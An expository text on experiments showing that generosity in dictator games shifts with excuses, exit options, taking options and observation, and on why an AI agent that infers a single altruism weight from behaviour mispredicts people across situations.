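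The results with the letters need not contradict those with the casino chips, because keeping the chips means holding on to a gift, while keeping a letter means taking money meant for a child. In Krupka and Weber's experiment, people were also more reluctant to take money from a stranger than to keep money they could have given away. Even when no one is watching, many people will go to some trouble to avoid taking what belongs to someone else, although they may feel no need to share what they regard as their own.

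## Whether the same person is consistent across these situations

Most experiments on excuses, exits, taking and observation put different people in each version of a game. They show that people give less on average when they can hide or avoid a selfish choice, but not whether the most generous people in one situation are also the most generous in the next. Testing that requires following the same people through many choices, or returning to them months or years later. Studies that do this provide the best evidence that people have stable social preferences.

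### Consistent choices at different prices

In an ordinary dictator game, giving a dollar costs a dollar. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied this price. Their 176 participants, all taking economics courses, divided tokens that could be worth more to one player than to the other. In one choice, a student had 60 tokens worth 20 cents each if kept and 10 cents each if passed on, so giving the recipient $1 cost $2. In another, the values were reversed and giving $1 cost 50 cents. Most students made eight choices, and 34 made eleven. The experimenters picked one choice at random and paid it out.

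GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, tests whether a person's choices could all come from one fixed ranking of outcomes. Suppose a student divides 60 tokens, each worth 20 cents if kept and 10 cents if passed to the recipient. The student keeps 10 and passes 50, so the student gets $2 and the recipient gets $5. The student could have had $5 and left the recipient $2, with 15 tokens to spare, and so seems to prefer the more generous outcome. In a second choice, the token values are swapped, and the same student keeps 50 and passes 10, which gives the student $5 and the recipient $2. This contradicts the first choice, because the student could again have chosen the generous outcome with 15 tokens to spare.

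Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves, and for 14 of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction. Just three were seriously inconsistent. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 78 percent of simulated people who chose at random failed it with eight choices and 95 percent failed with eleven. Andreoni and Miller also created artificial participants by mixing different students' choices, and at least three-quarters of those failed too.

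The students were consistent in different ways. Forty of them kept everything every time. Twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whichever player could get more money for them. The other 100 resembled one of these groups without matching it exactly. Andreoni and Miller described them with the formula

U = [a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where x and y are the two payoffs, a is the weight on one's own payoff, and ρ (rho) is how willing the person is to accept inequality in return for a larger total. At ρ = 1 the formula ranks outcomes just as x + λy does, with λ = (1 − a)/a. As ρ falls, equality matters more. The table shows the share of tokens that each of the three looser groups would give away according to the estimates, leaving out random error.

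| Group | Giving $1 costs 50 cents | Giving $1 costs $1 | Giving $1 costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly selfish | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Mostly interested in equal payoffs | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| Mostly interested in the total | 62% | 28% | 9% |

In an ordinary dictator game, where giving $1 costs $1, the last two groups look fairly similar. When giving becomes cheaper, one group passes on far more tokens and the other slightly fewer. A single altruism weight estimated from the ordinary game would not capture this difference.

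These results show consistency within one session, with the same degree of anonymity throughout. Andreoni and Miller left two double-blind studies out of their comparison with other dictator experiments because that procedure seemed to change the situation too much. Average giving in those studies was 9 and 15 percent, compared with 23 percent among Andreoni and Miller's own students when giving $1 cost $1. They accept that anonymity and framing may shift people's preferences, and they left the question of whether the shifts are systematic to later research.

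Passing the test is also weak evidence about why people give. A student who mainly wants to look fair can pass it as easily as one who cares about the recipient, if each choice offers the same chance to look fair.

### The same students three months later

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) tested whether people's choices were stable over time. In February 2010, 200 students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person. In some cases, the other person had first done something kind or unkind. Three months later, 174 of the students came back and faced the same choices again.

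The researchers let the altruism weight depend on whether a person was ahead of or behind the other player. They sorted people into types using a statistical method that doesn't require the types to be defined in advance. Three types fitted the data best. The weights below are in the units of the simple formula U = x + λy, so a λ of 0.15 means a person would pay up to 15 cents to give someone else a dollar.

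| Type | Share of students | λ when ahead | λ when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | close to 0 | −0.78 |

Even here, nobody has a single λ. A strongly altruistic person puts more than four times as much weight on the other player's payoff when ahead as when behind. The weight also depends on whether the other player has been kind. A strongly altruistic person who is ahead will pay up to $1.59 to give a dollar to a player who has been kind.

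No purely selfish type appeared, although 23 percent of Andreoni and Miller's students had kept everything. The two results are compatible because Andreoni and Miller never let anyone give a dollar for less than 25 cents, so a person with a λ of 0.15 would have looked completely selfish.

Of the 160 students in the main analysis, 121 (76 percent) were the same type in both sessions. By chance, about 42 percent would have been. The researchers excluded 14 other students whose choices were too erratic to estimate. Counting all of them as unstable would lower the share to 70 percent, still well above chance. People who were averse to being behind changed type most often.

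In the second session, the students also played ten trust games. The first player could trust the second, who could then keep 1,200 points or give up some of them so that the first player got 900. The cost of repaying trust rose from 0 to 900 points over the ten games. Personality, cognitive skills and background explained 5.9 percent of the variation in whether people repaid trust. Adding predictions based on each person's type raised this to 34.9 percent, and then adding each person's individual weights raised it only to 37.4 percent.

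The jump from 5.9 to 34.9 percent makes the types look more informative than they are. The types' predictions account for the cost of repaying trust in each game, while a person's personality and background stay the same in all ten. Knowing only that people are less trustworthy when it costs more could explain some of the variation. People averse to being behind were also predicted never to repay trust, but they did so about as often as moderate altruists.

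Some results also depend on who takes part. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in Germany in which about two-thirds disliked both having more than others and having less. This pattern did not form a separate type among the Zurich students.

These weights don't transfer easily to the baseline of the hidden-information experiment either. Choosing $5 each over $6 and $1 requires a λ above 1/4, so only the strongly altruistic type, about 40 percent of people, should reliably make the fair choice, but 74 percent did in Dana and colleagues' baseline. The two groups of students may have differed, and a game with one obviously fair option may also put more pressure on people to look fair than a long series of choices does.

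### Six years in a Vietnamese village

In the longest of these comparisons, *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, 2012) followed 196 households, nearly all of a village in the Mekong delta, through four events from 2005 to 2011. The researchers designed two of the events and only recorded what happened in the other two.

| Year | What households could contribute | Anonymous | Gave nothing | Average contribution |
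|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Their own money, for a bridge | No | 46% | 40,000 dong |
| 2009 | Part of a 400,000-dong gift, for a better bridge | Yes, except to the collectors | 2% | 270,000 dong |
| 2010 | Days of work on the road to the bridge | No | 76% | 0.4 days |
| 2011 | Part of a 200,000-dong gift, in a game unrelated to the bridge | Yes | 5% | 126,000 dong |

The amounts changed a lot, but households that gave more in one year tended to give more in the others. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, and the correlation between the first and last events, six years apart, was 0.20. With that correlation, if both measures followed a bell curve, a household in the more generous half in 2005 would have about a 56 percent chance of being in that half again in 2011.

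Carlsson and colleagues consider these correlations large, because even people with fixed preferences don't give every time. In their example, half the population never gives and the other half has a 20 percent chance of giving to any charity. Although no one's preferences change, the correlation between giving to one charity and giving to another is only 0.11. A low correlation is therefore compatible with stable preferences, but also with preferences that have changed a good deal.

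The highest correlation, 0.37, was between the two events in which neighbours or village officials could find out who had contributed, even though one involved money and the other work. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that some households may be consistently more sensitive to social pressure. The correlation between the two anonymous events was 0.28, and the four correlations between an anonymous event and a public one averaged 0.21. These figures fit their suggestion, but people also gave up their own money or time in both public events, while in both anonymous ones they gave away money they had just received.

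The weakest correlation was between the work in 2010 and the game in 2011. It was close to zero after the researchers accounted for treatment differences and how much each household used the bridge, while the other correlations mostly remained. Since the study measured households and not individuals, some of the stability may come from family circumstances that the researchers couldn't fully account for.

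### From the laboratory to everyday life

Other evidence that people are consistent across settings is weaker. Carlsson and colleagues describe a study by Benz and Meier (2008) in which giving in a laboratory game correlated positively but fairly weakly with the same people's actual donations to charity. Laury and Taylor (2008) found weak and mixed relationships, and some laboratory measures of altruism predicted smaller donations. In Peru, Karlan (2005) found that people who returned more money in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans, but people who sent more as first players were not.

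Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) also found that laboratory games predict behaviour in the field only weakly. Even inside the laboratory, Blanco and others (2011) found that Fehr and Schmidt's model described groups reasonably well across four games but explained individuals' choices much less well. When Brosig and others (2007) repeated games with the same people over a week, giving fell and only the selfish participants behaved consistently.

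Personality measures are no better at predicting generous or cooperative behaviour in economic games. *Understanding moral wiggle room* (tho Pesch, 2023) reports, from a 2020 meta-analysis by Thielmann and others, average correlations of 0.20 for honesty and humility, 0.22 for a tendency to feel guilty, and 0.26 for social value orientation, which is how much weight people usually put on others' interests. The last figure is surprisingly low, given that the standard test of social value orientation is itself a series of dictator games.

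Noise explains part of this. A single choice is a poor measure of a person, just as one exam question is a poor measure of a student. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. If the true correlation is 0.7 and both reliabilities are 0.4, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.28. This helps explain why Bruhin and colleagues, who used 117 choices per person, found more stability than studies based on one or two. But averaging over many choices doesn't make the next single choice any easier to predict.

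Fehr and Charness's review is more favourable to the laboratory, finding that its results agree with evidence from outside it on matters such as wage inequality and morale, resistance to wage cuts, collective action and occupational choice. Social preferences can matter in all of these areas even if one gift in a dictator game is a poor guide to how a particular person will behave at work.

### How rankings can last while averages change

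People can keep their place in a ranking while the whole group becomes less generous. In this invented example, five people each divide $10, first in public and then in private.

| Person | Gift in public | Gift in private, version 1 | Gift in private, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $5 | $3 | $1 |
| Ben | $4 | $2 | $0 |
| Chloe | $3 | $1 | $3 |
| Dan | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Eva | $1 | $0 | $0 |
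| Average | $3.00 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Correlation with the public gift | | 0.97 | 0 |

In both versions, privacy lowers the average gift by 60 percent, and the five private gifts are the same amounts in a different order. In version 1, people differ in a lasting way, and privacy lowers almost everyone's gift by $2. In version 2, someone's public gift doesn't predict their private one at all.

An experiment that puts different people in public and in private can't distinguish these two versions, because it doesn't show what the same person gives in both situations. Retesting people in an unchanged setting can't either, because in both versions Ana might give $5 in public every year. Researchers have to observe the same people in both situations, as the Vietnamese study did. Its correlations suggest that the truth is somewhere between the two versions.

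### One name for several motives

The four changes to the dictator game reduce giving for different reasons, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others.

| Situation | What changed | Prediction that failed | Explanation that fits best | How well the result replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Dictators could avoid learning the recipient's payoff | People use free information that would change their choice | Excuses that protect self-image, along with some indifference and inattention | Very well, but defaults and screen layout strongly affect its size |
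| Exit option | Dictators could pay $1 to leave without the recipient knowing | Nobody pays to avoid a choice they could make selfishly | Not wanting to disappoint the recipient or look bad to them | Fairly well, with similar avoidance in field experiments, but the original samples were small |
| Taking option | Dictators could take money as well as give it | A new option doesn't make an old one more attractive | A change in what seems acceptable | Well in direction, less well in size |
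| Observation | Dictators were more or less identifiable, or could let chance take the blame | Gifts don't depend on who can see them | Social image | Unevenly: real observers have a small average effect, and pictures of eyes don't reliably increase giving |

"Moral wiggle room" therefore covers at least three mechanisms. A person may expect others to think less badly of them, may believe a selfish choice has become more acceptable, or may expect to feel less guilty. These often occur together, because someone who believes keeping the money is acceptable will probably also expect less criticism and feel less guilt.

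What people consider acceptable and what others can see can change separately. Adding a taking option can make it more acceptable to give nothing, even though everyone still sees who gave what. A double-blind procedure hides who gave what but need not change anyone's opinion of what is fair. A dictator who feels guilty even about a choice nobody will discover may therefore give the same amount with or without the double-blind procedure.

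The original treatments also don't all work the same way. When two dictators share a recipient, an unfair outcome shows that both chose selfishly, so shared responsibility explains their choices better than having a good excuse does. The timer does hide the dictator's intentions.

tho Pesch notes how hard it is to separate social image from self-image, because an excuse that convinces other people may also convince the person who uses it. She describes an experiment by Grossman (2015) that varied what others would learn about a choice and how likely the choice was to count. He found evidence that people cared about their social image but not about their self-image. But other researchers have found signs of image concerns in completely anonymous games, where only self-image should matter.

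Excuses probably also affect some people more than others. Someone with no altruism and no interest in their image keeps the money with or without an excuse, and someone with a very high λ gives it away either way. Excuses should matter most to people in between, who care a little about the recipient and a lot about how they look. In the earlier numerical example of self-image and ignorance, for instance, only the people with a λ of 0.1 changed their behaviour. Generosity in an ordinary dictator game is therefore most misleading for people in the middle.

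### An illusion or a wider preference

Dana and colleagues described the preference for fairness in their experiment as illusory, because many people's generosity disappears when a selfish choice no longer reflects badly on them. The alternative view is that people do have stable preferences, but that these cover more than money. Combining the terms from earlier models gives

U = x + λy + μp + γN

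where p is how altruistic a choice makes the person look and N is how appropriate it seems. The weights λ, μ and γ belong to the person and stay the same, while p and N change with the situation. Hiding a choice changes p, and adding a taking option changes N, so the person behaves differently without wanting anything different.

Much of the evidence fits both views. On either one, a fixed λ alone is not enough, and someone with λ = 0 and a high μ matches both descriptions. The views differ on whether most people have any concern for others that persists when no one is watching or when they have an excuse to be selfish, and on whether sensitivity to image and norms is a lasting trait.

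The evidence is mixed on whether people stay generous in private. Dictators in the private exit game stuck to the gifts they had planned, and about half of the people who got a misdirected letter sent the money on, but nobody in Las Vegas shared their casino chips. Some concern for others remains in private, but its strength seems to depend on what people think they owe, and to whom.

There is less evidence on the second question. Krupka and Weber found that similar average weights on appropriateness worked in several games, but they compared groups rather than individuals. The Vietnamese households that gave more in one public event also gave more in the other, but either a lasting sensitivity to social pressure or a lasting difference in altruism could explain this.

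The wider preference is also harder to test, because researchers can use it to explain opposite results. Suppose someone gives $4 in public and $1 in private. A researcher can attribute $1 to altruism and $3 to image. If the same person had given $1 in public and $4 in private, the researcher could say that they disliked showing off. The wider preference predicts neither result, and cannot be falsified, when researchers infer p and N from the behaviour they are trying to explain, or add a new motive whenever the old ones fail.

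Independent measurements can prevent this. Outside raters, like those in Krupka and Weber's experiment, can judge how appropriate each choice is and how selfish it makes someone look. Researchers can then estimate each player's weights in two situations and use them, without adjustment, to predict the same player's choices in a third. The wider preference fails if these predictions are no better than those from a fixed λ, or no better than those from assuming that everyone responds to a change in the situation the same way.

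A more direct test compares how much each person changes between situations. If people have a lasting concern for their social image, those whose giving drops sharply when the game is double-blind should also be more likely to pay to leave a game without the recipient finding out about it. If they aren't, a defender of stable preferences could reply that the first game measures concern about the experimenter's opinion and the second concern about the recipient's. That may be true, but the model then needs two weights instead of one, and each has to predict behaviour that researchers haven't already used to estimate it.

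## What an agent gets wrong when it learns one altruism weight

How much people share depends on what they know, what else they could do and who can see them. An artificial agent that infers a single altruism weight can't represent these influences separately, so it attributes many of their effects to altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis have developed one of the more careful methods of this kind, which removes some sources of error but not others.

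### Separating altruism from personal taste

In their model, person i belongs to a group of n people and has the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of rₖ over the other n − 1 people)

where r is a person's intrinsic reward, or what they would want if nobody else mattered to them. Besides keeping λ the same whoever else is in the group, the model assumes that everyone knows what the others want.

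A cook who often passes onions to a colleague may want to help, or may simply like passing onions. From this one behaviour, the agent has to infer both r, the direct reward the cook gets from passing an onion, and λ, the weight the cook gives to the colleague's reward. If the onion is worth v to the colleague, the cook's total reward for passing it is r + λv. Suppose the cook's choices imply a total of 1 when v is 1. This could mean that λ = 1 and r = 0, or that λ = 0 and r = 1. If the cook then works with someone for whom v is 3, and the total rises to 2, only λ = 0.5 and r = 0.5 fit both totals.

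The agent doesn't know v either and has to infer it from the colleagues' behaviour, so it has to observe everyone in more than one group. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that with n + 1 people, each observed in two groups, an agent can recover every λ exactly and every r up to a constant, provided the two groups differ enough in how the same action plays out. The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly how everyone behaves, and that each person picks better actions more often than worse ones, given what the others do.

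They tested the idea on randomly generated games with three players, 512 possible states and five actions. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, their best method's error in estimating λ was 0.024 when given behaviour from four different groups, and 0.352 when given the same amount from only one. Two existing methods, each limited to one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. Another of their methods did almost as well with one group as with four, but was less reliable in games with four players.

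The other test was a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, two to a shift. Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one cook with an AI partner that used the rewards it had inferred and whose altruism they could set to any level. With their method, raising the partner's altruism made the remaining cook better off. With an existing method that had seen only one pair of cooks, raising it didn't help, and in some cases it made the cook worse off because the partner had misjudged what the cook wanted.

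All the players in these tests were programs with a fixed λ, so the results show that the method can find a fixed λ where one exists, but not whether people have one. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the model assumes altruism doesn't depend on context, and suggest letting it vary with the situation and with past actions.

### What a change of partner leaves out

Putting a person in different groups changes whose welfare is at stake, but not necessarily who is watching, what the person knows or whether they can leave.

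Suppose a manager stands behind the cook on both shifts, and the cook passes onions partly to look helpful. If looking helpful is worth the same to the cook on each shift, the method will count it as part of r, as if the cook enjoyed passing onions. If it is worth more when the colleague needs the onion more, the method will count it as part of λ. Either way, the agent will overestimate how many onions the cook will pass once the manager has left.

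The model could handle this case, because r may depend on the state of the game, which could include the manager's presence. But the agent would need to have seen the cook both with and without the manager, and to have recorded whether the manager was there each time.

Willful ignorance is harder to fit into the model. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that people know each other's rewards, which they consider reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. Without this assumption, behaviour would change as people learned more about one another. But the assumption excludes the choice that needs explaining in the hidden-information experiment, where dictators decide whether to learn what the recipient gets.

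### Letting the motive change over time

Another approach is to let a person have more than one reward function. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) does this for public goods games, in which each player chooses how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor money.

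The cost and benefit of contributing a dollar are the same in every round, so a person with a fixed λ in the simple formula should contribute either everything or nothing throughout, unless they are trying to influence later rounds. Real contributions vary much more than this.

Hausladen and colleagues collected 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants. They grouped people whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the ups and downs came in different rounds. For each group, they inferred two reward functions, one mostly cooperative and one mostly selfish, and the probability of switching between them from one round to the next.

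The model lets a person's motive change. Some people kept to one motive, including steady contributors and people who never gave much. But 21.4 percent, whom the researchers call Switchers, changed motive in roughly 40 to 50 percent of rounds. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in seven-round games, 10 percent in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games. The researchers suggest that people try both approaches at first and settle on one if the game lasts long enough. They advise partners to be patient with a brief lapse, since a Switcher will often return to cooperating.

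The evidence that Switchers are a distinct type isn't conclusive. A player who tossed a coin every round would also switch about half the time and would score much the same on the measures that define the group. Adding the second reward function improved predictions of choices that weren't used to fit the model, but it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises complexity (lower is better).

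The model also doesn't link changes in motive to changes in circumstances. Each group has fixed switching probabilities, and players in all the games received the same kind of information about what others had contributed. An agent using this model could predict that a person may turn selfish next round, but not that this is more likely when the person has an excuse. Hausladen and colleagues add that people with different motives may contribute in similar ways.

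### An illustration with one weight and two situations

The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from any study, although the choice rates are real. It uses the two options from the hidden-information experiment, A ($6 for the dictator and $1 for the recipient) and B ($5 each). An agent assumes that dictators value outcomes at x + λy and choose by the logit rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain:

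chance of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^−(4λ − 1))

The term 4λ − 1 is the utility of B minus the utility of A. The agent uses this difference unscaled, which assumes a sensitivity of 1. A higher sensitivity would mean that dictators make fewer mistakes.

Dana and colleagues found one rate when the recipient's payoffs were visible and another when they were hidden in the conflict game. The table shows what the agent would infer from each rate, and from equal numbers of both kinds of choices.

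| Choices the agent learns from | Share choosing B | Inferred λ | Recipient's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs visible | 74% | 0.51 | $3.96 |
| Payoffs hidden | 37% | 0.12 | $2.48 |
| Equal numbers of both | 55.5% | 0.31 | $3.22 |

An agent in the recipient's place that had learned only from visible payoffs would expect $3.96 in the hidden version and get $2.48. If it learned from both kinds of choice, its λ would predict 55.5 percent for each, which is 18.5 points too low when payoffs are visible and 18.5 points too high when they are hidden. After 10,000 choices of the same kind, the standard error of λ would be only about 0.005, but both predictions would still be 18.5 points off.

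These errors can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the agent can either take a certain $3 or rely on the dictator. With a λ of 0.31, it would expect $3.22 from the dictator and always turn down the $3. That would be right when the payoffs are visible, but would lose it an average of 52 cents when they are hidden.

In Larson and Capra's double-blind experiment, where the rates were 78 and 22 percent, the same calculation gives a λ of 0.57 when payoffs are visible and −0.07 when they are hidden. The negative weight can be explained by many dictators not looking at the hidden payoffs. This is much simpler than the literal interpretation, that dictators would pay a little to make the recipient worse off.

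None of these numbers is precise. If the 37 percent is 6 of 16 dictators, the λ of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.13. For Larson and Capra's hidden version, with 2 of 9 dictators, the standard error is about 0.2.

The original experiment also found an unusually large effect. The average fall in Vu and colleagues' pooled data is 15.6 points, which would reduce the original 74 percent to 58.4 percent and give a λ of 0.33. The recipient would get $3.34 instead of $3.96, and an agent that learned from both kinds of choice would be off by about 8 points for each kind.

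### Adding a weight for having no excuse

A natural repair is to add a term θ (theta) that makes B more attractive only when the dictator has no excuse for choosing A. It stands for the wish to look decent, to others or to oneself. The difference in utility between B and A is then

4λ + θ − 1 without an excuse

4λ − 1 with one

Choices made when payoffs are visible aren't enough to separate the two weights. A rate of 74 percent implies only that 4λ + θ is about 2.05, and many combinations of λ and θ give that total.

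| λ | θ | Chooses B, payoffs visible | Chooses B with an excuse | Chooses B, payoffs visible, recipient gains $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 74% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.12 | 1.58 | 74% | 37% | 82% |
| 0 | 2.05 | 74% | 27% | 74% |

Only the middle row also fits the 37 percent from the hidden version, with a λ of about 0.12 and a θ of about 1.58. This dictator would give up 12 cents for the recipient to have a dollar, and $1.58 to avoid making a selfish choice without an excuse.

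The last column shows another way to tell the rows apart. If B gave the recipient $8 more than A instead of $4 more, a dictator with a higher λ would be more likely to choose it. This works only if θ stays the same when the recipient has more to gain. Refusing to give up $1 probably looks worse when it costs someone else $8. If so, θ would rise too, and the agent would count some of the dictator's concern for appearances as altruism.

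### Choices made in ignorance

A more basic problem with the λ of 0.12 is that it assumes everyone in the hidden version compared $1 for the recipient with $5, but about half of the dictators in the conflict game never saw those figures. Without them, A is the better choice at any λ, so choosing it is almost no evidence of how much a dictator cares about the recipient.

A model without θ can even explain both rates. Suppose everyone has a λ of 0.51, but half of the dictators don't look and always take A. The other half look, and 74 percent of them choose B. The overall share choosing B is then 37 percent, as observed.

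To decide between these explanations, the agent needs data from dictators who had an excuse and also knew the payoffs, as in the timer experiment, where a computer might choose first. If not looking at the payoffs were the only explanation, about 74 percent should have chosen B, but only 45 percent of those who chose in time did. The share would have been only 59 percent even if everyone the computer cut off had been about to choose B. This favours a positive θ, though the sample is again very small.

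An agent could avoid misreading choices made in ignorance by recording what each person knew and estimating λ only from those who looked. In the original experiment, 75 percent of those who looked chose B, which gives a λ of 0.52, almost the same as when the payoffs were visible. In Larson and Capra's version, 40 percent did, which gives a λ of 0.15. But people who look may care more than people who don't, so a λ estimated this way may be too high for everyone else.

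Such an agent would still be wrong about who looks. With a λ of 0.52, looking is worth about 55 cents. If the agent applies the logit rule to that decision as well, it predicts that 37 percent will stay ignorant, which is close to the actual 44 percent, but mostly by luck. When Grossman changed which choice required a click, between 3 and 45 percent of dictators stayed ignorant, but the agent would predict 37 percent every time because the payoffs never changed. It would also treat paying to stay ignorant as an expensive mistake.

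An agent that records what people knew would still overestimate how many will choose B when the payoffs are hidden. It would predict 57 percent, which is 20 points too high. About half of that error arises because the agent overestimates how many people will look. The rest arises because it predicts that some people will choose B by mistake without looking, which nobody in the conflict game did.

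### Preferences and decision rules

Both explanations of the 37 percent combine a guess about what people want with a guess about how they make decisions. In one, people care about the recipient but often fail to look, while in the other, they care less and respond to an excuse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general and that observing more behaviour doesn't remove it.

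They describe a person by a reward function R, which captures what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π (pi), where

p(R) = π

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Dictators who choose B might therefore care about the recipient and act sensibly, hate the recipient and consistently do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and choose B out of habit.

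Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these silly-sounding alternatives. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program for "this person wants to do exactly what they do" needs little more than a description of the behaviour. An explanation that most people would accept also has to describe human biases in detail, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function, so that the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it, hardly changes the program's length.

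The mathematical results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" is hard to define. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But the practical conclusion doesn't depend on all these details. An agent needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and it can't get these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, since people often agree about one another's motives.

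The illustration sets the sensitivity to 1, which is an assumption about the planner. Each row below fits the rates of 74 and 37 percent exactly.

| Sensitivity | λ from visible choices alone | λ after adding hidden choices | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | −0.02 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

If the agent assumes people make few mistakes, it will infer some altruism and little concern for appearances, but if it assumes they make many, it will infer no altruism and a great deal of concern for appearances. Varying the price of giving, as Andreoni and Miller did, would help to estimate the sensitivity, but only if people follow the logit rule. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid relying on one exact rule by looking for rewards that make the observed behaviour nearly optimal, though they admit it is unclear whether their measures of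 near-optimality capture human irrationality.

How much a wrong explanation matters depends on the agent's purpose. If the agent already knew how a person would act in every situation, it could predict that person without knowing why they act that way. But real agents see only a few situations and use their explanation to predict the rest, so a wrong explanation can produce wrong predictions.

An agent that wants to help people needs to know why they act as they do, even if it predicts their behaviour well. Suppose it can decide whether to show people how their choices affect others. Someone who cares about others but often forgets to check would probably welcome the information, while someone who avoids it to keep an excuse would rather not have it. Both might choose fairly once they see it, so their later behaviour wouldn't tell the agent whether it had helped them.

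### What to record and what to vary

The easiest improvement is to record, for each choice, what the person knew, whether they had chosen not to know more, what other options they had, and who could connect the choice to them. An agent that stores only the payoffs can't distinguish a dictator who kept $6 knowing what the recipient would get from one who didn't look.

Recording whether a person was observed or had an excuse helps an agent only if these conditions vary across the choices it sees. If it has only seen people act in public, labelling every choice as public teaches it nothing about how they act in private. It needs to see the same kind of choice with and without an observer, or with and without an excuse.

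Information, exits, taking options and observers can each be present or absent, which gives 16 possible situations. If their effects simply add up, five well-chosen situations are enough to estimate them, a baseline and one for each change. But one effect may depend on another. For example, someone who can leave quietly may no longer care whether the payoffs are hidden.

It also takes many choices to learn about one person. Suppose an agent sees someone make ten choices with visible payoffs and ten with an excuse, and the rates are 74 and 37 percent as before. Even if the person knew the payoffs every time, the standard error of θ would be about 1, against an estimate of 1.58. The agent would need about 40 choices of each kind to halve that error. A sensible agent would therefore start from the average across people and adjust it slowly for the individual.

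Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting altruism depend on the situation, but this has a similar problem. If the altruism weight λ can take any value in any situation, it will fit everything the agent has already seen but predict nothing about a new situation. To make predictions, the agent needs some rule for which situations are alike.

An agent that records what people do in private is a kind of observer. People may behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them, so some of the behaviour the agent treats as private may be a response to the agent.

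### Asking what the situation calls for

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the fixed reward function. It argues that people act as if they were answering three questions from the political scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation.

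Leibo and colleagues represent a person as a language model with a memory. The model retrieves relevant memories, adds what the person sees, and predicts what such a person would do next. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, so the model predicts that she will eat the apple. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, the model predicts that she will eat the banana. The prediction changes even though she likes apples as much as before, and nobody had to assign a number to how much she likes them.

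One argument is that no single scale of utility can describe behaviour without reference to context. Someone may belong both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club that prefers smoky whiskies. The first group has no opinion about which whisky is best, so there is no sensible way to average the two groups' preferences. People follow one group's preferences in some situations and the other's elsewhere.

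This approach fits much of the evidence from dictator games. A dictator who can take money as well as give it is in a different kind of situation, where people may normally behave differently. Leibo and colleagues also say that people usually act appropriately without thinking about it, which might help explain why the default has such a large effect on whether dictators look at the recipient's payoff.

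The question "what does a person like me do here?" explains willful ignorance and paying to leave less well. Someone who avoids information to keep an excuse seems to know what the situation would call for if they looked, and to prefer not to find out, so they aren't just doing what it calls for. A language model could learn that people behave this way, but the question doesn't explain why they would pay to leave.

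The approach can also explain any behaviour after the fact, unless researchers measure appropriateness independently. Krupka and Weber measured it with ratings, and their utility function still had fixed weights. So an agent can use fixed weights as long as it measures the context separately, even if Leibo and colleagues are right that utility makes no sense without context.

A practical partner model based on this idea would use a language model to judge what people consider acceptable in a new situation, then estimate how much a particular person cares about that. Researchers would need to check the judgements against ratings from real people, and the predictions against choices the agent hadn't seen. Correctly predicting the results of the dictator game and its variants would be weak evidence that the language model can handle an unfamiliar situation, because it may have read about those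 games.

### When one weight is good enough

A single weight can work well if the agent uses it in the same kind of situation where it learned it. A λ of 0.51 correctly predicts that 74 percent of dictators will choose B when the payoffs are visible. Some of that 0.51 reflects a wish to look decent, but the prediction still holds because dictators have the same wish whenever the payoffs are visible. Similarly, someone who has only dealt with colleagues in front of the whole office doesn't need to know how generous they are in private until they have to rely on that generosity.

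A single altruism weight can also be good enough when the agent's decision doesn't depend on whether the payoffs are hidden. In the illustration, the recipient gets $2.48 or $3.96 on average, depending on whether they are. An agent that could take a guaranteed $2 instead should rely on the dictator in both cases, and one that could take a guaranteed $4.50 should take it in both. The agent needs to know which case it is in only if the guaranteed amount is between $2.48 and $3.96.

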